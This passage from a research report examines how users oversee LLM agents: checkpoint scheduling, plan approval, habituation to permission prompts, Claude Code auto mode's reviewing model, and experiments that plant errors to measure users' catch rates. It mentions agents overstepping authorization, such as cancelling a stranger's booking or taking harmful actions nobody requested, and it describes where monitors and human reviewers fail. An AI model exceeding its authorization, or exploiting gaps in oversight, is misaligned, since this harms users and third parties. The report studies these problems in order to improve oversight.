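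Tasks took 13.54% less time with the checkpoints, an average of 229 seconds instead of 265. Users spent more time confirming but less time finding errors and waiting for the agent to redo its work. Each confirmation was 38% quicker because users only had to consider the most recent steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end.

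The time saved depended heavily on when the agent made its error. Checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, they increased the time by 4.5%, because the user had already gone through checks that found nothing and there was little work to redo.

The average probably overstates how much time users would save in practice. Every task in the timed comparison contained an error, and the only error-free trial was an extra one, added to keep participants from expecting a mistake each time. At the success rates the model used, about a third of runs would contain no error, and in those the extra checks only add time. The savings would shrink further with a more reliable agent. For a 16-step task, the model places a check after nearly every step when the agent is right 70% of the time or less, and only at the end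 when it is right 99% of the time.

### Approving the plan first

A plan gives the user something to check before work begins. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how much this helps in a study of 248 people recruited online. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment. The six tasks were a pair of currency exchanges, a credit card repayment, a TV repair booking, changes to an alarm, a return flight and a trip to Japan. The agent's plans were flawed for the first three tasks, which participants saw as riskier, and correct for the other three.

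He and colleagues divided participants into four groups of 60 to 64. One group could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Another had to check every action as the agent carried out the plan, and could approve it, give feedback or specify a different action. A third did both, and the fourth did neither. The table gives the share of tasks that ended with a correct result.

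| Task (agent's plan) | No involvement | Checked actions | Edited plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchanges (flawed) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Card repayment (flawed) | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair (flawed) | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm (correct) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flight (correct) | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Japan trip (correct) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

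Neither kind of involvement significantly improved results across all the tasks. Editing helped with the currency exchanges, where the plan put both transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one. But it made results on the alarm task significantly worse, because some people made a correct plan worse. Plan quality fell in all three tasks that began with a correct plan.

Checking actions helped significantly only with the Japan trip. The plan was fine, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and some users corrected the choice. Checking actions didn't help with the currency exchanges, where users who approved one exchange never saw a prompt for the other and couldn't add a missing step once the agent had started.

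A correct plan didn't guarantee a correct result either. Of 717 cases where the plan got the top rating, 235 still ended wrongly. In about half of these, the agent chose the right kind of action but filled in a wrong detail. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than those in use in 2026, so the failure rate is out of date. The kind of failure is still relevant, because a plan to "book a morning flight" can't show the user a date that the agent hasn't entered yet.

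### Plausible plans and trust

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if someone trusted a top-rated plan or distrusted a lower-rated one. Involving participants in planning didn't improve calibration on any task, and worsened it on the alarm task. Calibrated trust in the execution outcome was also about the same in all four groups, at 64% to 66%.

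The figures for the two groups who couldn't edit the plans are the easiest to interpret, because everyone in them saw the same plans. Averaged over the tasks, about 13% of these participants distrusted the flawed plans and about 13% distrusted the correct ones, so their distrust was unrelated to whether a plan was flawed, much like User C's random refusals in the worked example at the start. He et al. think the plans were convincing because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote that they mostly left the default plans alone because "they looked fine".

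Some of this trust was more reasonable than the score implies. The plan for the card repayment counted as flawed, yet with no user involvement it led to the right result 78% of the time. The plan for the Japan trip counted as correct but led to the right result 6% of the time, so people had some reason to distrust it. The flaw in the currency plan was also hard to recognize, since the plan mentioned both exchanges. A user had to remember from the tutorial that the agent would turn each main step into a single action.

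People approving a plan shouldn't need to know how the agent's software works. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step of the plan. In one case, this would have revealed that the agent was going to make only one exchange when the user had asked for two. They also suggest a simulated run, so the user can inspect the outcome before the agent acts for real.

Involving users also lowered their confidence and increased their mental workload. The drop in confidence might have been useful if it had been largest for the flawed plans, but there is no sign of that in the calibration scores.

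### Saving time and preventing harm

All of Zhou and colleagues' calculations assume that the agent can redo a wrong step. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains why it often can't. The software can always restore an agent's context, meaning the information it is working from, to an earlier state by deleting whatever came later. Changes to the outside world can be reversed only in part, depending on the action. For example, if an agent has sent an email, the recipient will still have it after the record of sending it is deleted from the agent's context.

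A schedule that minimizes time can therefore omit a check before the step where it matters most. Suppose an agent is right 99% of the time at each step of a 16-step task, and step 12 sends an email to a customer. With the timings Zhou and colleagues used for image editing, the model puts the user's only check after step 16. The agent would have made at least one error by the end of step 12 in 1 − 0.99^12 = 11% of runs. In any of those runs, the customer could receive a wrong email before the user had checked anything.

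Adding a check at step 12 wouldn't solve this, because the model places checks after steps, and the email would already have gone. The designer has to split the step into preparing the email and sending it. If the model's redo term for sending is set extremely high, the model will put a check between the two. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest extending the redo term to cover money, emotional costs and risk. They also suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy, but leave both ideas to future work.

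Mandatory checkpoints are the better choice for irreversible actions because they stay in place as agents improve, whereas checks meant to save time should become rarer.

Software can identify many of these steps in advance. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes, R0 to R4, by what recovery is possible, and its default is to ask the user before any action in R2 to R4. It warns that an action can do serious harm even if somebody can compensate for it later. For example, an agent that cancels a patient's appointment may be able to book another, but the patient might have to wait three more weeks. Reversibility is therefore a good reason to skip a confirmation only when the harm in the meantime is small.

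### Combining the plan with a later confirmation

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a workshop for 40 people from Thursday to "next Tuesday". The agent could propose this plan:

1. Find a free room for 40 people on Tuesday 20 October, 10:00 to 12:00.
2. Reserve it (free to cancel).
3. Give up the room for Thursday 15 October (someone else may take it).
4. Email all 40 participants (can't be recalled).

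When the user approves the plan, they confirm which Tuesday they meant and that they are happy to lose the old room. The agent can then carry out the first two steps without asking. It should stop to confirm before giving up the old room and again before sending the email, when it can show the user the actual room, message and recipients. None of these existed when the user approved the plan, so that approval can't cover them.

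The order of the steps also matters. If the agent leaves the irreversible steps until last, a mistake that the user finds at the confirmation wastes some work but does no further harm. For example, an agent moving a group of 40 people to a new room would save nothing by giving up the old room first, and could leave them without one.

This arrangement needs three confirmations, however many clicks the agent makes in between. If the agent is unreliable or the task takes an hour, the designer can add checks at intervals to save work. A short task may need only one confirmation. If the user asks the agent to send a fixed sentence to a named colleague, the plan already contains everything a later confirmation would show, so a second one is useful only if something has changed.

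Current models seem to handle being stopped partway through a task well, though such a stop could derail them. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) put approval checkpoints into customer-service tasks for an online shop and ran 100 cases twice with each of three models, once with an approval and once with a rejection. After an approval, the models completed the action in 96, 97 and 100 of the cases. None of them carried out an action after a rejection, although with only 100 cases per model, each model's true rate of doing so could be as high as 3.7%.

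### When a changed plan goes back to the user

Plans change as agents learn more, and asking about every change would bring back the problem of checking every step. If the booking site is down and the agent reserves the same room by another approved route, the user doesn't need to know. If a room is available only at 15:00, the agent has to ask, because the user approved 10:00.

An agent should ask the user again when a change to the plan affects the goal, adds an action that is hard to undo, raises the price above what the user accepted, involves people or data that the original plan didn't mention, or uses a method that the user had no reason to expect. For example, Andrew might well have approved a plan to "see whether I can move up the waitlist", but the agent would have needed to ask him again once it discovered that it could cancel a stranger's reservation.

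Zhou and colleagues' model can also handle a new plan by keeping the steps the user has verified and calculating a new schedule for confirming the rest. This schedule determines when to ask next, but not whether the user would still agree to what the agent now intends to do.

An LLM can help spot such departures. In a permissions experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a model reviewed 18 agent actions in advance and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. Because this was a small set of prepared examples, such a review should supplement, not replace, the fixed list of actions that always need confirmation.

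For the workshop, the new question could begin: "The room is free at 15:00, not 10:00. Four of the 40 participants have another meeting then." If the user is away, the agent can hold the new room as long as cancelling is free, but it should keep the old one and not send the email until the user answers.

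## Why users approve without checking, and what can be done

The plan for moving the workshop needs three confirmations, and each shows the user something new. Programmers who work with agents, however, can get dozens of prompts in a single job. Wang and colleagues give the example of asking Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, to reorganise login code. In its manual mode, the agent asks before it changes a file or runs a command. Nearly all of these requests are harmless, so users soon learn to approve them.

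This is habituation, which means people pay less attention to a prompt that appears often and is almost always harmless. Security researchers studied it in browser warnings and consent dialogs long before LLM agents existed.

### Habits from other dialogs

Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were less likely to consent when the request was polite or the button text pointed out that they had a choice, although social psychology suggested the opposite. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the long text that people accept to install a program, the more likely they were to consent.

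Böhme and Köpsell found that people were more willing to consent when a dialog resembled a licence agreement. They concluded that licence agreements had probably trained people to accept anything that looked like one. The experiment didn't test this directly, because it varied the dialogs and not the users' past, but it is hard to think of another explanation.

If they are right, users may already be in the habit of approving without checking when they see an agent's first approval prompt. A small box with a highlighted "Allow" button looks like hundreds of others they have dismissed.

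Böhme (2011), in *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, describes attention as a scarce economic resource. Each unnecessary prompt uses up some of the attention that other warnings need, but the developer who adds the prompt doesn't bear the consequences. In an agent, a stream of questions about file edits could make a later question about a payment less effective, even if a different company wrote the payment tool.

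### When people do heed warnings

People heed some warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how users of two browsers responded to 25.4 million real warnings. The warnings covered sites that spread malicious software, phishing sites that trick people into giving away passwords, and sites whose identity the browser couldn't verify (SSL warnings). The table shows how often users clicked through anyway.

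| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Unverified identity (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

These rates are well below the common estimate. Wang and colleagues, for instance, write that users click through more than 90% of SSL warnings without reading them. Some laboratory studies of older browsers found rates that high.

The first two kinds of warning were nearly always right, but a badly configured server could easily set off an SSL warning. Users took the reliable warnings more seriously, as habituation would predict. But the warnings also differed in design, and the large gap between the browsers' SSL warnings shows that false alarms can't be the whole explanation.

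Chrome's SSL warnings give more direct evidence. The most common error accounted for 56% of the warnings, and users clicked through 82% of those. Expired certificates accounted for 18%, and users clicked through 57% of those. Users clicked through about half of the warnings for the most common error within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt see this as consistent with warning fatigue. But someone whose favourite site triggers the same false warning every day is right to click through quickly, so speed alone doesn't show that a user has stopped thinking.

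Their paper also explains why rates like these are hard to compare between products. Suppose someone leaves one suspicious site after seeing a warning, but continues to another nine times. Chrome warned people every time, so it would record nine click-throughs in ten warnings, or 90%. Firefox remembered the first click-through and didn't warn about that site again, so it would record one in two, or 50%.

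### What a 97% approval rate can show

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93%. The company thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve by reflex.

They may well do so, but the approval rate can't establish it. If 1% of prompts are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Suppose users see 1,000 prompts and refuse 30 of them:

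| Wrong proposals in 1,000 | Approval rate of a perfect reviewer | Possible catch rate with 30 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0% to 100% |
| 30 | 97% | 0% to 100% |
| 100 | 90% | 0% to 30% |

Unless more than 3% of the proposals are wrong, a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users miss errors. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

By June 2026, 62% of users had also either told Claude Code to stop asking about certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) or used a mode that skips permission prompts altogether. As with Firefox's remembered exceptions, this changes which prompts are counted, so a rise from 93% to 97% needn't mean that people were paying less attention.

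The 39% for plans is useful mainly as a contrast. It shows that users haven't got into the habit of approving everything the agent puts in front of them, but not that they are good at finding errors in plans. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, rejecting it early wastes little work, and many rejections may mean "yes, but do the second part differently". In He and colleagues' experiment, people's trust in a plan was only weakly related to whether the plan was flawed.

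### The test with a dangerous command

To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

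Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic then ran the same commands past auto mode, in which a separate model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them (89%). The published counts are enough to reconstruct how the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

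Adding the testers' checks to auto mode would have made little difference. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it let through, so using both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation. Ordinary Claude Code users refuse 3% of all prompts, and people who refused at that rate at random might catch nearly as many dangerous commands as the testers did late in a session. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. Testers who approved everything quickly may have reached their fiftieth prompt more often than careful ones, which would produce some of the same decline even if no one's attention changed.

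The 17% matters more for design than the decline does. Even early in a session, about five testers in six approved the command, so repetition within the session can't explain most of the failures. Testers may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, not understood the command, or not cared what happened to a project that wasn't theirs. Showing fewer prompts would help only with the failures caused by repetition.

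### How far to believe it

Anthropic sells the product, and it published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default for several subscription plans. It also had a position to defend, since it had already warned against requiring manual approval for every agent action, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports. Both are reasons for someone else to repeat the study, though a gap between 14% and 89% is too large to attribute to a favourable choice of statistics.

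The artificial setting is a bigger problem. A command that deletes a project is dangerous to its owner, but a tester in a practice environment has nothing to lose and is there to finish the task. The thesis *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* notes that people are more willing to take risks in a laboratory than in daily life.

Akhawe and Felt give an idea of how large this effect can be. In one laboratory study, 20% of participants heeded a Firefox SSL warning, and nearly half said they had felt safe in the laboratory or had wanted to finish the task. In the field, 67% of users heeded a very similar warning, more than three times the laboratory rate. If the testers' catch rate is too low by the same factor, people working on their own projects would stop about 45% of dangerous commands. This is a rough guess, because the wording of the Firefox warning had changed between the two studies.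 But even 45% is only about half the share that auto mode stopped.

The study also has no figure for how often testers rejected harmless actions. Auto mode's figures come from Anthropic's earlier tests, in which it blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' real work. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so real users do catch some of them.

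That earlier post makes a more modest claim than the August one, that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had turned off permission prompts but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The posts could both be right, because the tester study measured how people respond to a stream of prompts, not how well they can review a command when they try.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the kind of work they were doing. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flagged in each mode. Flagging twice as many harmless sessions in auto mode would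 cut its percentage almost in half without preventing any harm.

Two outside firms tested auto mode against attacks, but neither studied how people use it. For a separate project, Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analyse about 250,000 conversations. It kept only limited rights to review their work. Letting outside researchers study permission prompts on similar terms would be more useful than another study by the company.

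### Do experienced users trust the agent more wisely?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

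Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users have switched from approving each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder is more skeptical, noting that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. That figure means little on its own, for the same reason as the 97%. If only 9% of turns need an interruption, even a perfect supervisor would leave 91% uninterrupted.

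Some of the increase in interruptions would happen even if users' judgment stayed the same. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but one who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt it, so the same objection would be counted as an interruption instead of a refusal.

The experienced users were also unusual. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before Anthropic published the study, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five every day. People who distrusted the agent, or for whom it worked badly, had probably stopped using it before reaching that point. The rise may therefore be partly due to those people leaving, rather than to anything the remaining users learned.

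To show that trust becomes better calibrated, researchers would need to know which turns went wrong and whether experienced users interrupted those turns in particular. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions, as classified by a model). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. So users were often responding to real problems, but the figures don't measure how many they missed.

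The change looks more like a new habit than proof of better calibration. The habit may be sensible for programming, where a user can usually undo a bad edit, but it would be a poor one for an agent that sends email, because the user may interrupt too late.

### Fewer prompts, and different ones for high stakes

Designers can greatly reduce the number of prompts by having agents ask only about irreversible actions. In the February study, Anthropic had a model classify nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would prompt the user 8 times per 1,000 actions. Even if the model had missed four-fifths of the irreversible actions, the agent would prompt the user only 40 times per 1,000.

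If designers don't reduce the number of prompts, users will do it themselves, less carefully. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission prompts. Many users have also created permanent rules that let the agent run any program in a common programming language, which allows it to do almost anything. Wang and colleagues warn that "always allow" buttons keep expanding what an agent may do, and that nothing reduces it again. Permission limited to one task and one folder would remove most of the same prompts without leaving the agent with access the user has forgotten about.

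Another way to reduce prompts is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where its mistakes can't reach anything important. This limits the damage whether or not the user is paying attention. But an agent that has to send email or use a company's database needs access outside the sandbox, and somebody has to decide how much.

The prompts that remain should look different from routine ones. In the tester study, the dangerous command appeared in an ordinary permission prompt, so the 13.6% applies to prompts where only the text sets the important question apart. A separate screen for payments, with the amount in large type, might work much better. That would fit Böhme and Köpsell's finding that people accepted less readily when the dialog looked less like the ones they were used to. The effect will probably wear off if the special screen appears every few minutes, so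 it should be reserved for actions that are both rare and serious.

A plan is a good place to ask users about the goal and the method, because they are evidently willing to dispute plans. The later confirmations are still needed.

### Making approval harder

Akhawe and Felt found little sign that adding a second click or an "Are you sure?" makes people slow down. Chrome users clicked through malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox users, even though Chrome's warnings took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one. Firefox's SSL warning took three clicks, and 84% of people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when they see the warning, and that further clicks just carry out that decision.

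The researchers didn't design the study to test this, and they allow that clicks might deter people once the process is hard enough. But a harder process delays users who have checked properly as much as those who haven't.

Requiring effort from users before they approve an action is more likely to help if the effort requires them to check the action. An agent about to pay an invoice could ask the user to type the amount they expect before it shows its own figure. A user expecting £180 would then discover that the invoice was for £1,800, even if they were in a hurry. Knutsen and colleagues' memory experiment gives this some indirect support, since it helped when users repeated a value themselves. Users wouldn't put up with this for every file edit, but it might be acceptable for a large payment to a new recipient.

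Links to further information don't help much either. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of SSL warnings, so anything that could change the decision has to be in the prompt itself.

### Undo and automated review

Claude Code's auto mode relies partly on the user's ability to undo changes. The agent can edit files inside the user's project without review, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can compare or restore them. The user only needs to notice an error while it can still be undone.

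For most other actions, auto mode uses the second model, which looks for harm and judges whether the user authorized the action. This is close to intent anchoring, which in April Wang and colleagues found in none of the 21 systems they studied. When the model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

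Automated review could also make users' own checks more effective by selecting which actions they are asked about. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. At the error rates in Anthropic's earlier tests, the review would flag about 17 of the harmful actions and 40 of the harmless ones. If it sent every flagged action to the user, they would get 57 prompts instead of 10,000, and about three in ten would be for something harmful. Prompts that are right this often should hold people's attention much better, as the malware warnings did. Nobody has yet measured how well people judge actions selected this way, and users would never see the three harmful actions that the review missed.

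In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The model's instructions do include a rule that would have fit Andrew's gym booking, which is to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Even with automated review, an agent needs a fixed list of actions that always go to the user for approval.

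### A safe action can still be the wrong one

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps for individual and team subscribers. It added that the data in its August article were specific to Claude Code. Outside programming, a check for dangerous actions would miss many misunderstandings.

Suppose a user asks an agent to move Friday's meeting with Sam, meaning the one next week, and the agent moves this week's. Changing a calendar entry is harmless and easy to reverse, and the user did ask the agent to move a meeting, so a reviewer looking for danger would be right to allow it. The 89% therefore doesn't measure how many errors of this kind auto mode would stop.

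Manual approval gave the user at least a chance to notice the wrong date. If the agent no longer asks for permission, it needs another way to show how it understood the request, such as the message "I've moved this Friday's meeting with Sam to Monday at 10:00" with an undo button beside it. The user may ignore the message too, but it takes a few seconds to read and doesn't require another approval.

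## Testing whether users' trust matches what the agent understood

When an agent's message shows that it has moved the wrong Friday's meeting, only some users will notice. A designer can measure how often users notice such errors by having the agent deliberately show wrong interpretations of their requests and counting how many of these errors users stop.

Researchers know the right answer in advance when they plant errors, but judging real actions afterwards is harder. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that when reviewers rated the risk of 125 agent actions, they agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If reviewers disagree about whether an action was risky, a user who approved it hasn't clearly made a mistake.

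### A test procedure

1. Choose requests that people really make. Have each participant settle the details first, for example by picking travel dates and a budget on a form, and then make the request in their own words. The form records what they meant.
2. Replace some of the agent's correct readings with wrong ones of several kinds, as in the table below.
3. Leave most of the readings right, and check that they are, because the agent will also make mistakes of its own.
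4. Assign each participant to a form of confirmation at random, and put the planted errors at random points in the session.
5. Record each decision, how long it took, and how likely the participant thinks it is that the agent had the request right.

| Planted error | What the user wants | What the agent proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | Move next Friday's meeting with Sam | Move this Friday's meeting |
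| Wrong record | Refund Maria Lopez's order | Refund another customer with the same name |
| Wrong scope | Delete the drafts in one folder | Delete the drafts in its subfolders too |
| Right goal, unauthorized means | Get a place in a full class | Cancel someone else's reservation |

The last kind needs a clear limit, such as "Don't change anyone else's booking", or participants could reasonably disagree about the right answer. Its catch rate also needs to be measured separately, since someone who spots every wrong date may still approve a method they had no right to allow.

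Participants should have something at stake. A bonus for each correct result gives them a reason to check, and letting them leave when they finish gives them a reason to hurry, as they would at work.

With implicit confirmation, an objection counts as a catch if it comes before the action takes effect, whether or not the user says "no". Later corrections belong in a separate column. Asking users how confident they are may itself make them check more carefully. Leaving that question out for half of the participants and comparing the two groups' catch rates would test this.

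### How many errors to plant

Suppose a team plants 20 errors and users catch 10. The observed catch rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from roughly 28% to 72%. If users catch 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%.

Twenty errors per form would usually be enough to detect a gap as large as RoomLine's (90% versus 48%). A team needs about 80 errors per form to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 60%. It needs more if each person gives several answers, because a careless person is likely to miss more than one error.

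Errors should also be rare, as they are in a good agent. Hossain and colleagues made half of the requests in their approval-screen study unsafe, and they recommend varying that share in future. A reasonable design would give 50 people per form 40 prompts each, two of them wrong. Each form would then have 100 planted errors and 1,900 correct readings. The team could compare the two forms overall, but about 25 errors of each kind per form would be too few to say much about wrong dates in particular.

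Calculating the false rejection rate requires the correct readings. Without them, a form of confirmation that scared users into refusing everything would get a perfect score.

### Scoring confidence

A team can turn these confidence ratings into a Brier score, where lower is better. For each reading, take the probability the user gave that it was right, subtract 1 if it was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result, then average the squares. Here, three users judge the same four readings:

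| | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User D | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.210 |
| User E | 90% | 90% | 90% | 20% | 0.018 |
| User F | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |

User E recognised the wrong reading and got by far the best score. User F knew only that the agent was right three times in four, not which reading was wrong, but still scored better than User D, who was too confident.

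A score therefore means little until we compare it with the score User F's strategy would get. If the agent is right 95% of the time, anyone who always answers "95%" scores 0.048, which looks excellent.

When Hossain and colleagues tested the approval screens, they scored people's confidence in their own decisions. The average score improved from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with the ledger, but people also made more correct decisions with the ledger. Someone who always gave their group's overall accuracy as their confidence would have scored 0.216 with the short description and 0.155 with the ledger. Most of the improvement therefore came from better decisions, and with either screen, people's confidence was only a weak guide to which of their decisions were wrong.

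### Better judgment or fewer approvals

A new screen can raise the catch rate by helping users recognise errors or by making them more reluctant to approve anything. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates these two effects. It assumes that each proposal looks more or less right to the user, who approves it if it looks right enough. Right proposals look better on average, but some wrong ones look better than some right ones.

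Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Bias, written c, describes where the user draws the line. A negative c means that they lean towards approving. The formulas are

d′ = z(share of right proposals approved) − z(share of wrong proposals approved)

c = −½ × [z(share of right proposals approved) + z(share of wrong proposals approved)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). A user who approves at random has a d′ of 0, however often they approve.

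With the short description, people in Hossain and colleagues' study approved 91.7% of benign requests and 55.0% of unsafe ones, so d′ is 1.38 − 0.13, or about 1.26. With the ledger, they approved 85.8% and 24.2%, so d′ is 1.07 + 0.70, or about 1.77. These figures and those in the table were calculated for this report from the published counts and don't appear in the paper.

| Screen | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
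|---|---|---|
| Short description | 1.26 | −0.75 |
| Exact values | 1.45 | −0.56 |
| Full log | 1.60 | −0.35 |
| Ledger | 1.77 | −0.19 |

People became better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, but they also became less willing to approve requests. If only their willingness had changed, they would have approved about 33% of unsafe requests and 79% of safe ones. If only their ability to tell the two apart had changed, they would have approved 45% and 95%. Greater reluctance therefore accounts for much of the fall in unsafe approvals, and better judgment explains why approvals of safe requests fell so little.

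The evidence is also stronger for the change in willingness than for the gain in sensitivity. If we treat all the decisions as independent, the 95% interval is −0.02 to 1.06 for the gain in sensitivity and 0.30 to 0.84 for the shift in bias. Each person made 12 decisions, so the true intervals are probably wider. I still think the ledger probably improved people's judgment, but I'm not confident.

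*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the general point that accuracy and agreement with an AI system can stay the same while people's threshold for accepting its output changes. A tendency to approve isn't necessarily a fault, because *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that accepting more of an AI system's advice improves results when the system is more accurate than the person it advises.

The formula for d′ fails when a user catches every error, because z is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

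### What questionnaires leave out

A trust questionnaire takes much less work than planting errors, and some are well made. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, describes a three-item scale. Its scores changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and they predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. But the review adds that a high or low score can't establish good judgment, which requires trust that changes with the evidence and actions that suit the risk.

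What people say about a system can also differ from how they use it. In the interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway because nobody else was available at two in the morning. Continued use is also weak evidence that trust is warranted. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports that people kept using chatbots despite errors because the chatbots made them feel more capable.

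Asking users about each proposal separately, as He and colleagues did for agents' plans, comes closer to measuring whether their trust is warranted, but researchers still have to compare the answers with what the agent actually understood.

Satisfaction scores don't capture errors that users haven't noticed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in the tau-bench tasks. The customers judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the benchmark's automatic check to be successful. Conversations usually failed because the agent had left the database in the wrong state. The customers were sometimes right, because the check accepts only one outcome and some of the tasks contain mistakes. In other cases, they may not have known what the agent had changed.

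### How trust changes with use

A single session can't show whether users learn when to trust the agent. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions in turn with an AI adviser that argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, so they hadn't learned whether to believe their adviser.

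Users of an agent know what they asked for, which gives them an advantage over the participants in the study by Jones and colleagues, who chose questions that most people find hard. But users may not get timely feedback. Someone who approves a hotel booking for the wrong week, for example, may not find out until a month later. A test over several weeks should therefore tell participants about their mistakes only when they would learn of them in real use.

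Trust can also fall without becoming better calibrated. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 203 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share. The assistant asked only for data it needed in 15 of the 20 questions, and also asked for data it didn't need in the other five. Among the participants, 82.8% chose "always share" at least once when the assistant asked only for data it needed, and 74.4% did so when it also asked for data it didn't need.

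The study found this apparent loss of trust after visible mistakes by comparing two kinds of question within one session, not by comparing the same people before and after. People also had fewer chances to choose "always share" in five questions than in 15, which could explain some or all of the drop. The "never share" figures are more convincing because the proportion of people choosing it at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8% despite fewer chances.

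People refused to share unneeded data more often when they recognised that it was unneeded. Wu and colleagues had asked them beforehand which data each task required. When people correctly thought an item was unnecessary, they refused to share it 62.5% of the time. When they wrongly thought it was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time. A general loss of trust would not have helped them identify which item to refuse. They were probably more careful than usual, since the study began with questions about privacy and every decision came with a warning.

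Some researchers want software to track users' trust continuously and intervene when it is misplaced. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that keeps two running scores between 0 and 1. One estimates the user's trust, mostly from whether they accept each answer and partly from their ratings. The other estimates how trustworthy the system is. If the trust score exceeds the trustworthiness score by more than a set margin, the chatbot warns the user to verify its output.

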